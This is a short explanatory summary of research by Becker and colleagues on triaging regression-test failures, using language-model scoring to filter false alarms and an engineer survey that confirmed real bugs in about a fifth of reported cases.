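A test that passes before a code change and fails after it may have detected an intended change rather than a bug. Becker and colleagues examined 600 cases by hand and found many false alarms from tests that depended on how the code was written. Some expected one function to call another a certain number of times, and others used badly built stand-ins for other parts of the system. Language models and a set of rules then scored the failures, and discarding those with the lowest model scores cut human review work by about 70%.

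After this screening, the team asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight (19.5%) confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. This rate applies only to the cases people chose to report. The rate among all failing tests must be much lower, since Becker and colleagues note that almost all of them were false alarms.

Harman and colleagues had suggested that at least 80% of the alarms should be real, but only about 20% in the reported cases were confirmed as real bugs. Becker and colleagues consider this tolerable because the engineers didn't have to read any test code. They answered a simple question, such as whether a value that used to be true should now be false, and could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most. An automatic filter would have no engineer to dismiss the false alarms, so it would reject correct code.

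The method also needs an earlier version of the code that mostly works correctly. A newly generated function has no earlier version, and a fix for a bug in the old code can look like a mistake, as it can in AdverTest.
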